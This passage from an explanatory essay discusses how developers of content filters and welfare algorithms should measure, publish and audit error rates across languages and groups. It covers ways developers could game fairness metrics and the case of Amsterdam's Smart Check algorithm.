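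One objection to publishing error rates for small groups is that they are statistically unstable. A single wrong flag in Yoruba would raise its rate from zero to 0.33%, above the Spanish rate, and a newspaper could turn either figure into a misleading headline. Publishing the count and interval is still better than leaving Yoruba out, because the interval shows how uncertain the rate is. Further testing would also reduce the uncertainty. Four rounds of 300 different messages without a wrong flag would lower the upper limit to about 0.32%, provided the filter stayed the same. Wu and Bodhwani accept estimates that borrow information from larger groups, as long as the researchers state their assumptions. A developer has good reason to withhold a figure when the group is so small that readers could identify its members, but the report should then disclose the omission.

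Developers can also game any published measure. The developer in the example could add 18,000 Hindi greetings to the test, none of which the filter flags. This would lower the Hindi rate from 1.0% to 0.1%, below the English rate, without any change to the filter. A developer could also train the filter on the test messages, or merge Hindi with Spanish under "other languages".

A fixed test plan and a description of the messages make these tricks easier to spot, but someone independent still needs to check the figures. Zornetta (2026) argues that transparency reports must be independently verifiable, and notes that critics have long seen platforms' reports as public relations. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to undergo independent audits, but these aren't a complete answer because the platforms pay for them. An auditor could more easily catch gaming if it drew its own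 sample of messages and kept it secret until after the test.

A critique in Verfassungsblog (2025) calls the act's reporting a ritual that puts form over substance, but also argues that comparing the documents produced under the act has great potential. Such comparisons seem useful for error rates too. If a platform reports hardly any wrong flags in a language but reverses many of its decisions in that language on appeal, at least one of the figures needs explaining.

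Critics of fairness targets also worry that a developer could close the gap by making the better-served groups worse off. In the example, the filter could flag more harmless English and Spanish messages until all three larger languages had a rate of 1%. Every measure of the gap between those languages would then fall to zero, but the change would add 195 wrong flags without helping any Hindi speakers. The report should therefore compare each group's rate with its rate in the previous version, and treat a smaller gap as an improvement only if the worst-served group's rate has fallen.

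There is some evidence of this danger in face recognition. Linghu and colleagues note that systems trained to ignore demographic information often become less accurate overall, because that information helps tell people apart. Balancing the training photos between groups can also reduce accuracy. Their method remained competitive in accuracy, so developers don't always have to choose between accuracy and similar error rates across groups.

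The most important objection for a safety team is that pressure to cut false flags will weaken protection. Suppose the developer raises the threshold for Hindi, which cuts false flags from 1.0% to 0.3% but increases misses from 11% to 25%. On a day with 990,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful Hindi messages, the system would flag 6,930 fewer harmless messages and miss 1,400 more harmful ones. That may be a good trade for mild insults, but it probably isn't for threats or instructions for making weapons. Hindi speakers are also the people most likely to receive the Hindi abuse that the system misses.

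This is a reason to publish both error rates at the same threshold, so that nobody can present one without the other, but not to leave false flags uncounted. A developer that measures only misses has an incentive to flag too much, and the harm falls mostly on the groups the filter handles worst. Al Hasan and Biswas's audit of refusals also showed that reducing one error doesn't always increase the other.

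### Amsterdam's welfare algorithm

Even a careful report can be out of date soon after release. In 2021, Amsterdam began testing whether an algorithm could detect welfare fraud fairly. The algorithm, Smart Check, used 15 pieces of information about each application for social assistance to pick out those that needed further investigation, and a member of staff then checked them. A false rejection here is an honest applicant whom the algorithm selects for investigation.

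Amsterdam did much of what critics of such systems recommend. It tested its Smart Check algorithm for bias, found some and revised the algorithm. The city's entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms describes an analysis of sensitive characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality. The city then piloted Smart Check on real applications. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women, and the city abandoned the system.

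The worst-affected groups may also have changed. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* says that the algorithm unfairly targeted migrants and men at first, and Dutch nationals and women later, although the developers had reweighted the data to correct the bias. This blog summary is weaker evidence than the city's own figures would be. If it is right, an evaluator who checked only the groups targeted at first would have reported a success.

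A correction can fail in live use for several reasons. Smart Check learned from past applications, and new applicants may differ from earlier ones. If past decisions about whom to investigate were biased, an algorithm tested against those decisions would score better by repeating the bias. A pilot may also include so few people from some groups that chance affects their results. To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator would need the counts for each group from both the test and the pilot.

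After journalists from three news organisations made a public records request, the city released several versions of the algorithm and data on how it had assessed real applicants, according to the Pulitzer Center. This allowed outsiders to examine the case. Guo and Geiger (2025) reported on it that June in *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*. Few developers of AI assistants have given outsiders comparable material on their filters.

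The developer of a filter or an age check should repeat the measurements in the first weeks after release, whenever the model, threshold or policy changes, and at regular intervals in between. Each round should include the original test and a fresh random sample of real cases. If the results change on the original test, the software has changed. If they change only on the fresh sample, the users or their messages have probably changed. The sample has to include cases the check passed as well as those it flagged, because misses are found only among the passed cases. The developer should also decide before release which results would make it suspend the check.

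The AI Act will require something like this for high-risk systems, whose technical documentation must describe how the provider will evaluate performance after release. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on the monitoring plan. But one of the act's privacy safeguards may make this monitoring harder. Article 4a requires a provider to delete sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, so checking six months later whether the correction has lasted may mean collecting the data again.
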